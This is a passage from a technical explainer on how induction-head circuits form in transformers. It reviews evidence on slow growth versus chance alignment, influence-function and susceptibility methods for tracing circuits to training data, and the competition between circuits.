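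Dong tested this on parity, a task in which the model must report whether the number of 1s among $K$ chosen bits is odd. An incomplete circuit does no better than guessing on this task, because knowing all but one of the bits still leaves both answers equally likely. Models started with some parts already built and had to learn the rest. With three parts missing, the median wait was 4,550 steps for a three-part circuit, 6,225 for a four-part one and 5,412 for a five-part one. The wait therefore depended mainly on what was missing. These medians are very uncertain, however, and the intervals around them overlap within a range of 1,275 to 8,050 steps.

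The evidence from language models is weaker. Across 32 combinations of Pythia model, checkpoint and task, ablating one necessary head left a median of 17% of the ability, less than would remain if each part contributed proportionally. But if the output is the product $ab$, setting $a$ to zero makes the output zero even when $a$ and $b$ grew together gradually. Ablating a finished circuit shows that its parts depend on each other, which both accounts predict.

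Dong's own measurements also suggest that chance matters less for induction than for parity. An extra part multiplied the waiting time by more than 11 on parity, but by only about 1.26 in Pythia. Dong concludes from this that real circuits don't form by blind search. Dong also concedes that parts useful on their own form early, and limits the claim that parts appear all at once to the slowest remaining step.

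The mathematics of the chance account assumes mixing, which means that while a model is on the plateau, random fluctuations explore the possible weights thoroughly enough for the chance of success to settle at a steady rate. Dong states that nobody has proved this for transformers. The preprint also withdraws some earlier results. In one synthetic task with three or more parts, the models had learned an algebraic shortcut that needed only two, so the measured waits did not show how long the intended circuit takes to form.

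### Telling slow growth from chance

Random timing alone isn't evidence for chance alignment. In the two-part model with $s = 1$, a starting product ten times smaller delays the rise by $\tfrac12\ln 10 \approx 1.15$ units, about a quarter of the original wait. The rise would therefore come at different times in runs with different initial weights, even if nothing random happened after initialization. A better test is to save a model on the plateau and resume training from that checkpoint several times, with the data in a different order each time.

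| Observation | Slow growth | Chance alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Several runs resumed from one plateau checkpoint | rise at nearly the same time | rise at widely scattered times |
| Runs resumed from a later plateau checkpoint | have less time left to wait | have the same average wait as before |
| Strength of the missing parts on the plateau | increases steadily | does not accumulate |
| Larger batches, which make the gradient less noisy | remove little of what drives formation | make lucky alignments rarer |

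The second row describes memoryless waiting, where the time already spent doesn't change the expected time left. If a circuit takes 1,000 steps to appear on average and hasn't appeared after 800, chance alignment still predicts another 1,000 steps on average, while slow growth predicts about 200.

Dong found both patterns, depending on task difficulty. Across 60 seeds per setting, easy circuits formed after a nearly fixed time, with a standard deviation of 7% of the mean. For the hardest circuits, waiting times were close to memoryless. The two accounts may therefore both be right about different circuits, with chance determining the timing when the gradient gives too little guidance.

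Most of the evidence on induction points to slow growth. Nichani and colleagues proved that an induction circuit can form under the exact average gradient, which contains no noise. Bietti and colleagues found a usable signal for each matrix once the later matrices had learned. The influential examples that *Mechanistic Data Attribution* traced were also spread evenly over training instead of clustering at the rise.

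Successful forecasts of when induction appears are further evidence. Dong measured when previous-token attention appeared in five Pythia models and found that induction followed at about 1.24 times that point in training. The same ratio predicted when induction would appear in six other Pythia models, with a median error of 5%. If the remaining wait were memoryless, meaning that its expected length didn't depend on how long training had already waited, the typical error would be about 12%, so the forecasts fit a steadier process better. But the test covered only six models, and five of them differ from the first group mainly in being trained on deduplicated data.

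*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports a similar regularity in 80 training runs. An early-warning signal appeared after 74% to 90% of the time to emergence had passed, with a median of 84%. Halving the learning rate made the gap between signal and emergence 2.27 times as long. The two-part model predicts a factor of 2, because time in that model is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The researchers then fixed a forecast window in advance and tested it at a new learning rate. Emergence fell inside the window in all five runs.

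The Pythia forecasts are compatible with the results of Lavie and colleagues and Baherwani and colleagues, although Dong presents them as a counterexample to both. Baherwani and colleagues showed that timing varies between seeds, which doesn't prevent someone from predicting it by looking inside a particular run. Lavie and colleagues' claim is about the previous-token head. Dong uses the appearance of that head to predict induction, so the forecasts don't show that the head itself is predictable. Aoyama and colleagues' law, which uses only the batch and context sizes, predicts the average timing but not the differences between seeds.

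### Whether the metric creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that discontinuous metrics can make gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a task counts as solved only if the model gets ten tokens in a row right, and errors on different tokens are independent. As accuracy per token rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, the share of solved tasks goes from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 60%, which looks like a sudden jump.

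Several checks count against this objection in the case of induction. In the GPT-2 model whose recall accuracy lagged slightly behind the other measures, Aoyama and colleagues also tracked the average rank of the correct token, which can improve long before accuracy does. The rank also changed abruptly, at about the same time as the prefix-matching score. So measuring accuracy makes the rise appear later but doesn't create it.

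Baherwani and colleagues used the probability of the correct token, which also stayed very low and then jumped. This is a weaker reply because probability is a curved function of the logits. If the log-odds of the correct token rise steadily through −6, −3, 0 and 3, its probability goes from 0.002 to 0.05, 0.5 and then 0.95. Their checkpoints were also mostly 1,000 steps apart, so a jump between two of them could have been a smooth rise over several hundred steps.

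Olsson and colleagues measured the in-context learning gap as a difference in loss, the quantity that training minimises, so the curved relation between probability and loss does not affect it. They found the same jump when they compared token positions other than the 50th and 500th.

A continuous metric can still fail to show the growth that precedes the rise. In the two-part model, the loss is continuous but has a plateau, while the logarithm of $u$ rises almost linearly from the start. Whether the rise counts as sudden also depends on the timescale. For $s = 1$, the product goes from 10% to 90% of its final value between times 3.5 and 5.7, so the rise takes more than half as long as the wait before it. Olsson and colleagues' window, from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, is as long as all the training before it, but it looks like a step because it covers only 1–2% of a large model's full training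 run.

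## Tracing a circuit to training examples and retraining to check

The claim that certain training examples caused a circuit means that if those examples had been left out of training, or given more or less weight, the circuit would have formed at a different time, at a different strength or not at all. If deleting the examples only delays the circuit, the rest of the data is enough to produce it, but not if the circuit never forms.

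The direct test is to retrain the model with the same starting weights and the same order of data, changing only the examples being tested. Repeating this for every example in a corpus would take far too much compute. Researchers therefore estimate which examples matter using a model they have already trained, then change a large group of those examples at once and retrain.

### What an influence function estimates

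Koh and Liang brought influence functions from statistics to neural networks in 2017. Suppose training has reached the weights with the lowest average loss, and let $f$ be any quantity that depends on the weights. The influence of a training example $z$ on $f$ is the rate at which $f$ would change as $z$ counted for more in that average.

Giving $z$ an extra weight of $\epsilon$ adds $\epsilon L(z)$ to the average loss and shifts its minimum by some amount $\Delta\theta$. The gradient must be zero at the new minimum too, which for small $\epsilon$ means

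$$H\,\Delta\theta + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z) \approx 0.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Solving for $\Delta\theta$ and multiplying by the gradient of $f$ gives

$$\mathcal{I}(z,f) = \frac{df}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

The example pushes the weights in the direction $-\nabla L(z)$. The inverse Hessian makes the weights move further in directions where the average loss is flat, because moving that way raises the loss on the other examples less. The gradient of $f$ then converts this movement into a change in $f$.

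A model with one weight shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose three training examples have the values 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on each is half the squared distance between its value and the weight. The best weight is the mean, 3, and the Hessian is 1. If $f$ is the weight itself, the influence of the example with value 6 is $-(3-6) = 3$.

| Change | $\epsilon$ | Estimated weight | Weight after retraining |
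|---|---|---|---|
| duplicate the 6 | 1/3 | 4 | 3.75 |
| delete the 6 | −1/3 | 2 | 1.5 |

The estimate has the right direction both times but the wrong size, because the formula describes a very small change, and duplicating or deleting an example is a large one.

### Scoring examples for one attention head

Earlier work mostly used the loss on a test example as $f$. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* replaces that loss with a probe of one component, and counts only the weights of that component:

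$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{MDA}}(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} L(z)^{\top}\;\hat H^{-1}_{\theta_{\text{sub}}}\;\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} f_{\text{probe}}(\theta, D_{\text{probe}}).$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $z$ | a training sample |
| $L(z)$ | the model's ordinary training loss on that sample |
| $\theta$ | all the weights of the model |
| $\theta_{\text{sub}}$ | the weights of the chosen component |
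| $\hat H_{\theta_{\text{sub}}}$ | an approximate Hessian for those weights alone |
| $D_{\text{probe}}$ | synthetic test sequences |
| $f_{\text{probe}}$ | how strongly the component performs its function on them |

For an induction head, $\theta_{\text{sub}}$ contains $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. The test sequences repeat random blocks of tokens, and the probe adds up the head's direct contributions to the logit of each token that induction would predict. For a previous-token head, $\theta_{\text{sub}}$ contains only $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and the probe is the average attention to the preceding position. A positive score predicts that giving the sample more weight would strengthen the head.

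The approximation is necessary because a Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. The query and key matrices of one head in Pythia-160M hold about 98,000 weights, so their exact Hessian has 9.7 billion entries. A method called EK-FAC approximates the Hessian with two smaller matrices. One describes how the inputs to the weights vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at their outputs vary together. For this head, the two matrices have about 600,000 entries in total.

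The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum, but the researchers compute the scores while the heads are forming, when the loss is still falling fast. The score is therefore best treated as a way to rank samples, and only retraining can show whether the ranking is any good.

### Deleting and duplicating samples in Pythia

The researchers trained the four smallest Pythia models from scratch, following the official recipe but saving many more checkpoints. For each model, they chose one induction head and scored every training sample in a window of steps around when the head formed.

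| Model | Training steps scored | Samples scored | Samples selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
| 31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 |
| 70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
| 160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 100,000 (80,000 for deletion) |

They then retrained each model in two ways. The deletion runs excluded the selected samples from the gradient, and the duplication runs included an extra copy of each. The paper gives the share of selected samples as at most 10%, which is correct except for duplication in the largest model, where it was 12%.

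Deletion delayed or weakened the rise in the head's prefix-matching score, and duplication made it happen earlier. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random samples had little effect. Previous-token heads, which had their own ranking of samples, responded the same way. The researchers also ablated the induction head in the 14M model and measured how much the correct token's logit fell. This measure ranked the runs in the same order.

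Those random controls don't rule out that the method merely finds text with many repeated pairs. To check, the researchers duplicated other samples that matched the selected ones in repeated pairs and triples of tokens, entropy and domain. The samples with the highest influence still worked best. Most of them are repetitive, though. The highest-ranked include XML settings files with long, nearly identical blocks, LaTeX, program code, database rows, and the string "Aczg" repeated over and over. Many look like junk that a data-cleaning filter might remove.

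Choosing samples for one head and then testing only that head can be misleading in larger models. In the 14M model, samples selected for one induction head also strengthened or weakened the others. In the 160M model, some heads became stronger and others weaker, with one head's score falling by 0.26. Testing only that head would have suggested that the intervention damaged induction, when other heads may have been performing it instead.

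#### A few strong samples and many weak ones

The top 10% of samples carry up to half of the total influence, but three further results count against the idea that a small set of documents builds the circuit.

First, every deletion and duplication run eventually reached about the same score. Second, the influential samples were spread evenly over the steps studied, and it didn't matter when they had originally appeared. Replacing the influential samples from steps 1,400–1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later intervals also worked better than using random ones. Third, the head's score kept rising even when the researchers masked the gradients of a random 95% of the samples.

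The result with 95% masked shows that a random 5% of the corpus contains enough repetition to keep the circuit growing. It doesn't mean that this 5% supplied a full training signal. Most optimisers rescale each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient, so masking most of a batch need not shrink the updates in proportion. Almost any text can make the circuit grow, and the influential samples change how fast it does.

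#### Synthetic copies of the influential text

If structure matters more than content, text with the same structure but different words should also work. The researchers gave the top 2,000 samples from the 14M model to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. It extracted about 900 templates and wrote programs to generate new text from them. The researchers then inserted 10,000 to 100,000 of the generated samples early in training.

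| | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 160M, templates from its own top samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without synthetic data | 0.432 | 0.472 | 0.304 | 0.508 | 0.508 |
| Score with it | 0.485 | 0.523 | 0.352 | 0.558 | 0.521 |
| Gain | 12.3% | 10.8% | 15.8% | 9.8% | 2.6% |

These scores come from the end of the formation window, so they measure an early difference rather than a lasting one. Synthetic text worked better than natural samples in small amounts, but natural samples worked better when the researchers inserted 100,000 of either, probably because the templates couldn't produce enough variety.

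The 14M templates worked in the 160M model, which the researchers take as evidence that the same structures drive induction at every scale. Yet templates from the 160M model's own samples hardly helped it, and scale invariance doesn't explain why. The ranking may be less accurate in the larger model, or the difference may be noise, since the comparison has only one score per condition.

For OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the researchers computed influence scores and inspected the top samples but did not retrain. These samples repeat less literally and include alphabetical word lists, tables of months and values, and product names with one letter changed each time. This fits the finding that induction heads in larger models often match loosely, but without retraining, the result only describes which samples the method ranks highly.

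### Susceptibilities and reweighting single tokens

An influence function is computed at one set of weights, whereas the susceptibility, which Baker, Wang and colleagues introduced for language models in *Structural Inference* (2025), uses a probability distribution over weights around the trained ones. The probability of a setting $w$ is proportional to $e^{-n\beta L(w)}$, multiplied by a factor that keeps $w$ close to the trained weights. A larger constant $n\beta$ makes the distribution favour settings with a low loss $L(w)$ more strongly.

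Let $\phi_C$ be the rise in the loss when only the weights of component $C$ change and all others stay at their trained values. Its average over the cloud, $\langle\phi_C\rangle$, measures how much freedom the component has to vary. Now shift the data slightly towards the token $y$ in the context $x$, by an amount $h$. If $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token, the susceptibility is

$$\chi^C_{xy} = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi_C\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\;\ell_{xy}-L\big].$$

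Researchers can estimate the susceptibility from the covariance without retraining. They sample many nearby settings and check whether changes to the component that raise the model's average loss raise its loss on this token even more. Suppose three equally likely settings have $\phi_C$ of 0, 1 and 2, and the loss on the token exceeds the average loss by 0, 2 and 4. The covariance is $10/3 - 1\times 2 = 4/3$, so the susceptibility is about −1.3, which means that more weight on this token would leave the component less room to vary. If the excess were the same in all three settings, the susceptibility would be zero.

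The two methods are closely related. If the cloud is a narrow bell curve around a minimum and the measured quantity is nearly linear there, the derivative of that quantity's average over the cloud is the influence function. The average can also reflect curvature that the influence formula ignores.

#### From a desired circuit to the data

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use susceptibilities in reverse. They put them in a matrix $\chi$ with a row for each attention head and a column for each token in its context. If $dh$ lists small changes in how much each token counts, then

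$$d\mu = \chi\,dh$$

predicts the resulting changes $d\mu$ in the heads. To find the data that would produce a desired change, they compute

$$dh = \chi^{+} d\mu,$$

where $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse. Many changes to the data can have the same predicted effect, and the pseudoinverse picks the smallest. For example, if one head has susceptibilities of 3 and 4 to two tokens and the target is a change of 1, the pseudoinverse gives weight changes of 0.12 and 0.16. The check is $3\times0.12 + 4\times0.16 = 1$. Changing only the weight of the first token would take 0.33, which is a larger intervention overall.

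With thousands of tokens, it helps to split $\chi$ into pairs of patterns, one across tokens and one across heads. Moving the heads along a head pattern then requires reweighting the tokens along the paired token pattern. Earlier work found that the second strongest pair in a small language model links repeated token pairs to the induction circuit. This pair accounts for only about 2% of the variance in the susceptibilities. It contrasts repeated token pairs with word endings on the data side, and the induction circuit with the other heads on the model side, so it's not a clean measure of induction.

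#### Token weights of 0, 1, 2 and 4

The model has 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each, with no feed-forward layers. Wang and Murfet scored each training token along the second pattern, where strongly negative scores mark induction. They gave tokens scoring below −2 a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the loss, depending on the setting. Tokens scoring above 0 kept a weight of 1, and tokens between −2 and 0 got intermediate weights. They trained four models with each setting for about 20,000 steps, well past the point when the circuit normally forms.

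| Weight on strong induction tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | almost no induction heads |
| 1 | usually one induction head, sometimes two |
| 2 | earlier and stronger induction |
| 4 | earlier and stronger induction, often with three heads |

Previous-token heads responded similarly. The model could still read the zero-weight tokens as context, but its predictions of them didn't count toward the loss.

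The models with ordinary weights had the lowest loss on the original data, so the extra induction heads did not produce a better language model. Setting the weight to 0 also changed the heads' susceptibilities to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets, which suggests that the intervention affected more than one circuit.

The experiment doesn't include a run that gives zero weight to an equal number of random tokens. The results with random samples in Pythia make it unlikely that such a run would also lose its induction heads. A more informative control would give zero weight to every token that completes a repeated pair, found with a simple text search. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model, and the experiment doesn't show that they select tokens better than the search would. Wang and Murfet's other main experiment, on matching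 brackets, is a harder test of the method because the method has to favour one algorithm over another.

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, report a similar check outside language. They trained a 15-million-parameter transformer to generate grids in which occupied squares form a connected path from bottom to top. Susceptibilities for the squares essential to the path suggested that a model would learn the rule faster from sparser grids, and models retrained on mostly sparse grids did. Susceptibilities for all squares together instead tracked how well the model was calibrated to different densities, so the prediction depended on choosing the right part of the loss to measure.

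### Why one intervention delayed the heads and the other nearly prevented them

Deleting the most influential samples did not change the Pythia models' final induction scores, while zero weighting left the 3-million-parameter models with scores near zero. The two interventions differed in how much they removed and for how long.

| | Deletion in Pythia | Zero weighting |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped counting | about 10% of samples | strong induction tokens wherever they occurred |
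| Signal removed | up to half of the estimated influence | most of it |
| Duration | a window of 800 to 1,200 steps | the whole run of about 20,000 steps |
| Data afterwards | ordinary text | none |
| Outcome | later formation, similar final score | almost no induction heads |

Repetition is so common in natural text that deleting a tenth of the samples would not remove it. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a training set of 41.7 billion tokens, 31.7% of which a model could predict by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same pair of tokens. If the Pythia data were similar, the deletion would have removed less than a third of the tokens predictable by copying, even if every token in the deleted samples were predictable this way.

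In the model of a circuit with two parts that scale each other's gradient, a partial loss of signal delays the circuit's growth. While the circuit is small, its strength grows in proportion to $e^{2st}$, where $s$ is the strength of the structure in the data and $t$ is training time. Suppose $s$ is normally 1 and an intervention halves it for two units of time. The circuit grows by a factor of $e^2$ instead of $e^4$. Once the data return to normal, it reaches $e^4$ after one more unit and then continues as before. If $s$ is zero throughout, the circuit never grows.

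This explanation fits both results, but neither study tested it by varying one factor at a time. The clearest test would be to give induction tokens zero weight for 1,000 steps in a Pythia model and then restore them, and to delete the most influential 10% of samples for an entire run. The studies also differ in other ways. Pythia has feed-forward layers, while the small model doesn't, and Wang and Murfet repeated about 4,000 steps' worth of data five times.

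Wang and Murfet write in their results section that suppression "almost entirely" prevented the circuit from forming. They omit "almost" in their conclusion, which is less accurate. Tokens with scores between −2 and 0 kept part of their weight, so some signal remained, and a much longer run might eventually have produced the circuit.

### Influence through earlier heads

An induction head relies on a previous-token head, so a training sample can help the induction head indirectly by strengthening the previous-token head. The method in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* would miss this effect because its formula includes only the weights of the head being traced and treats all others as fixed.

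The researchers traced each kind of head separately. They had considered adding up the influence along the whole path, but the total would not show whether a sample had acted on the previous-token head or the induction head. In the 14M model, the window for the previous-token head covers steps 0 to 1,199, and the window for the induction head starts at step 1,000. Samples that mattered only by preparing the previous-token head may therefore have come too early to appear in the induction ranking.

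A low score is therefore weak evidence that a sample played no part in building the circuit. High scores are better supported, because retraining lets every weight respond and so captures both direct and indirect effects. No experiment has yet deleted the samples that rank highest for the previous-token head, retrained the model, and measured the induction head. If the induction head formed late even though its own top samples were still in the training data, that would show how much of the circuit's dependence on data comes through the previous-token head.

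Susceptibilities are also computed with the other weights frozen, but Wang and Murfet used the responses of all 16 heads to choose their tokens. The pattern they amplified or suppressed therefore includes heads in both layers, although it doesn't separate their contributions.

### Whether an early start leaves a lasting advantage

If most models form the induction circuit anyway, forming it sooner may bring little benefit. In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this by training two models with 1.485 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens in different orders. One was trained on the data in the ordinary order, while the other started with 1.2 billion tokens selected to build the circuit.

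The researchers selected the samples by scoring them with Mechanistic Data Attribution on a separate model of 350 million parameters. The selected text first exercised both the link to the previous token and the matching of equal tokens, then mainly the matching. The best scores came from a checkpoint at which the circuit was still forming. In a comparison over 1.2 billion tokens, text chosen with that checkpoint led to a perplexity 2.6% lower than text chosen with the finished model. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.) Samples that would strengthen a finished circuit are apparently not the best ones for building it.

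| Tokens seen | Perplexity, ordinary order | Perplexity, circuit data first |
|---|---|---|
| 75 billion | 12.656 | 12.602 |
| 82 billion | 12.604 | 12.550 |
| 100 billion | 12.558 | 12.503 |

The model that began with circuit data stayed ahead to the end and in all six domains of the test data, but its perplexity was only 0.4% lower, a difference of about 0.004 nats per token. Chen and colleagues stress that it passed the other model's final result after 82 billion tokens, 18% fewer than the other model needed. But by then the learning rate was low and both curves were nearly flat, so a tiny difference in perplexity corresponds to billions of tokens.

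In three pairs of shorter runs, with 3 billion tokens each, starting with circuit data lowered perplexity by 1.0% to 1.6%, so the early benefit looks real. But the evidence that it lasts to 100 billion tokens comes from only one pair of runs, with one run per order.

The model that began with circuit data had stronger token matching, measured in a fixed set of heads, early in training but not at the end. This agrees with the Pythia models, which reached similar induction scores regardless of what happened during the window. Something outside those heads must therefore be keeping perplexity lower. An early circuit might have helped the model learn other things from the context, and those gains could have lasted. It's also possible that the chosen text taught something unrelated to induction, or that moving it to the beginning improved the mix of data later on. No run with a different selected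 beginning continued to 100 billion tokens, so the experiment can't show which of these explanations is right.

### From induction heads to in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads account for much of in-context learning in general, beyond literal copying. Retraining seems to offer the test that this argument lacked. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* retrained models after deleting or duplicating influential samples, and also measured how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of Wikipedia text than on the first 50 tokens. This difference was smaller in models with weaker induction heads and larger in models with stronger ones.

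The experiment is direct causal evidence, as the researchers call it, that the training samples affect both the induction heads and in-context learning. It does not yet show that the heads caused the change in in-context learning. Repetitive samples reward every component that uses earlier text, so they could also have improved in-context learning by another route. The researchers acknowledge that there may be hidden confounders. A stricter experiment would duplicate the same samples while holding the induction heads at their usual strength, and test whether in-context learning still improved.

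The choice of measure matters as much as the experiment's design. A head that only copied would widen the gap between the losses on early and late tokens, because later tokens have more earlier text to copy from. Few-shot learning, which means carrying out a task from a few examples in the prompt, is a different ability because the answer may not appear in the prompt.

Evidence from ablation conflicts on which attention heads matter most for few-shot learning. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* cites Crosbie and Shutova (2025), who found that ablating induction heads makes models worse at few-shot learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) instead attribute few-shot learning mainly to function-vector heads, which carry information about the task. They studied about a dozen models, including Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

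Part of the conflict may come from which heads each ablation removes. Many function-vector heads also score fairly high on induction, so removing a large share of induction heads would also remove some function-vector heads, and the damage would look like evidence for induction. To separate the two effects, researchers have to ablate each kind of head while sparing those that score high on both.

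Even for plain copying, a single head is often a small part of the explanation. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares the damage from ablating the strongest induction head in several small models with the damage from ablating 24 random heads. The induction head had a clear effect in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, a less clear effect in Pythia-410M, and little or no effect in the GPT-2 family, which backup heads could explain. Ablating the feed-forward block in the same layer did as much damage or more. Across eight models, those with stronger induction heads tended to gain more from context, but with so few models the correlation of 0.57 could easily have arisen by chance.

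Training data can apparently also strengthen the induction signature without improving in-context learning. Chen and colleagues cite Sabry and Belz's *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2026), which compares models trained with equal computation and distinguishes gains on induction tests from gains in in-context learning. Synthetic data that raises a prefix-matching score by 10% or 15% may therefore not improve in-context learning.

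The evidence that induction heads matter is therefore good for tasks that reuse earlier text, and much weaker for tasks the model has to infer from examples. Ablating heads in a trained model can't alone settle the role of induction heads in inferring tasks, because function-vector heads might need induction heads only while they form. Suppressing induction during training and then testing few-shot learning would address that possibility, provided the suppression didn't affect the model's other uses of context.

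## Which circuit forms when several fit the data

The loss depends only on a model's predictions, so two circuits that give the same predictions on all the training data have the same loss. Training may build one circuit in one run and the other in the next, or replace one with the other partway through a run. The outcome can depend on how much gradient each circuit receives while it forms, on the random starting weights, and perhaps on a bias toward simpler solutions. Researchers have studied these influences mainly on small tasks, such as recalling paired items, checking whether brackets match, and modular addition.

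### Induction and memorised pairs

A model can predict "Curie" after "Marie" from memory, or by using an induction circuit to find an earlier "Marie Curie" in the text. Musat and colleagues described both abilities with four numbers, three for the induction circuit and one for the memorised pairs. Their small model memorised the pairs first, and they proved that this reduces the gradient the induction circuit receives.

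Let $f_r$ be the share of queries about rare tokens, whose partners the model can't memorise. Let $f_v$ be the share of the remaining queries in which the context gives a token an unusual partner, as when "Antoinette" follows "Marie". Once the model has memorised the usual pairs, the gradient on the induction circuit shrinks by the factor

$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v.$$

With 10% rare queries and 20% altered pairings, this is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$.

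| Query | Share of the data | Answer from memory | Gradient left for induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| common token, usual partner | 0.72 | right | almost none |
| common token, altered partner | 0.18 | wrong | almost all |
| rare token | 0.10 | none | all |

The gradient on the correct token's logit shrinks toward zero as the token's probability nears 1. If the model confidently recalls a wrong answer, the gradient is about as large as in an untrained model with a large vocabulary.

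A smaller gradient delays the induction circuit but doesn't rule it out. In the two-part model of sudden learning, the wait is roughly inversely proportional to the strength of the signal, so a factor of 0.28 would make the wait about 3.6 times as long. Optimisers that rescale each weight's step could shorten the delay. The factor would fall to zero only if every query had a memorised answer.

The theorem holds in the limit of a large vocabulary and firmly memorised pairs. Its error is of order $|V|e^{-\delta} + 1/|V|$, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size and $\delta$ is the strength of the memorised pairs in logits. For 80 tokens, the first term is about 0.004 when $\delta$ is 10, but about 1.5 when $\delta$ is 4, which is too large for the theorem to be informative. The theorem also doesn't explain why memory comes first. Memory probably comes first because it needs only one part to grow,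 while induction needs three that depend on each other.

Burstiness has the opposite effect. Musat and colleagues prove that if the relevant pair appears $b$ times among $n$ pairs in the context, and $n$ is much larger than $b$, the gradient on the induction circuit is about $b$ times larger than if it appeared once. Each copy contributes the same signal, while the irrelevant pairs cancel on average. The two theorems are consistent with Chan and colleagues' finding that rare classes and bursty sequences favour in-context learning.

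### When in-context learning comes first and fades

The order can also be reversed. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer attention-only transformers on 20 pictures of each of 12,800 handwritten characters. The model saw two labelled pictures and had to label a third. One of the first two always showed the same character as the third, and each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either read the label from the context or recall it from training.

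Four tests distinguish the strategies. Suppose character X has label 24, character Y has label 25, and the model has to label a new picture of X.

| Context | Strategy that the test detects |
|---|---|
| X labelled 0, Y labelled 1 | reading the pair from the context |
| two other characters with their own labels | recall from the weights alone |
| another character labelled 24 | recall, provided the right label is in the context |
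| X labelled 25, Y labelled 24 | 25 indicates reading, 24 indicates recall |

In-context learning dominated early in training. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the model had both abilities. By the end, it always chose the recalled label when the labels were swapped, but it had hardly learned to recall a label that was absent from the context. Singh and colleagues call this final hybrid strategy context-constrained in-weights learning. The model remembers which label belongs to a character and uses this to choose among the labels in the context.

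Both strategies use the second layer in nearly the same way, to attend to a label and copy it. The change takes place in the first layer, whose heads at first attend to the previous token, so each label's position carries information about the picture before it. Later the heads attend to their own position, and the label positions lose that information. When the researchers put the final second-layer weights into checkpoints from after the initial plateau, behaviour hardly changed. When they froze the first layer at a checkpoint, the balance between the strategies stayed where it was.

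Because the strategies share a layer, one can help the other form. Singh and colleagues assigned new labels in every sequence, so that only reading from the context worked, and the model's learning plateaued for a long time. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer and unembedding from the finished hybrid model. That model had used in-context learning earlier in its training, so they repeated the experiment with weights from a run in which only the hybrid strategy was possible. Only weights saved after about 10 to 32 million training sequences made in-context learning possible. The strategies also compete. Models that had fully learned the hybrid strategy did not develop in-context learning when returned to the original data.

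A small mathematical model reproduces this history. Let $a$ be the first-layer part needed for reading, $d$ the part needed for the hybrid strategy, and $b$ and $c$ the parts they share. Each is a vector, stars mark the target values, and products are tensor products, which multiply every entry of one vector by every entry of the others. The loss is

$$\big(\lVert a^*b^*c^* - abc\rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert d^*b^*c^* - dbc\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert ad\rVert^2.$$

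The last term penalises having $a$ and $d$ together. If $\mu$ is zero, completing either strategy makes the first term zero, so the one learned faster forms and stays. If $\mu$ is positive, only the hybrid strategy can make the first term zero. Reading then appears first because $a$ has fewer entries to learn, and disappears as $d$ catches up.

This suggested a way to make in-context learning last. To read a label from the context, the model had to match two different pictures of the same character, which may have put this strategy at a disadvantage. Singh and colleagues made the matching picture identical to the one the model had to label, and in-context learning persisted. The same change prevented its decline in a 12-layer model for as long as they trained it. The change to the data determined which strategy the model kept, even though both remained available.

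### Three induction circuits for one task

Circuits that do the same job can also compete. An induction circuit needs heads in two different layers, so a transformer with three layers and one head per layer has three possible induction circuits, one for each pair of layers. Musat and colleagues trained such transformers on one task and varied the initial strength of two connections, the one that lets layer 2 match on layer 1's output and the one that lets layer 3 match on layer 2's output.

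| Layers of the winning circuit | Starting strengths that favoured it |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | strong match between layers 3 and 2 |
| 1 and 3 | strong match between layers 2 and 1 |
| 1 and 2 | both matches strong |

The strong start of a circuit's own parts explains only the first row. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a connection it doesn't use. Musat and colleagues suggest that the circuits in the second and third rows help each other because both need layer 1 to attend to the previous token. In their account, the circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both. A strong start for it holds back the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which makes the one in layers 1 and 2 more likely to form. Their plots of 12 training runs appear consistent with this, but they didn't test it by removing one of the competitors.

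### Counting brackets or checking their order

The competing circuits in these examples all answer the training questions by looking up a token, but competing circuits can also implement different rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained transformers to decide whether a string of brackets is well formed. A counting rule accepts the string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. A nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. The string "())(" satisfies the counting rule but not the nesting rule.

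Every training string satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, or neither, so a model could get perfect training accuracy with either rule. Strings with equal counts but the wrong order were used to test which rule a model had learned. Accuracy on these strings was defined by the nesting rule, so a model that counts scores 0 and one that checks nesting scores 1.

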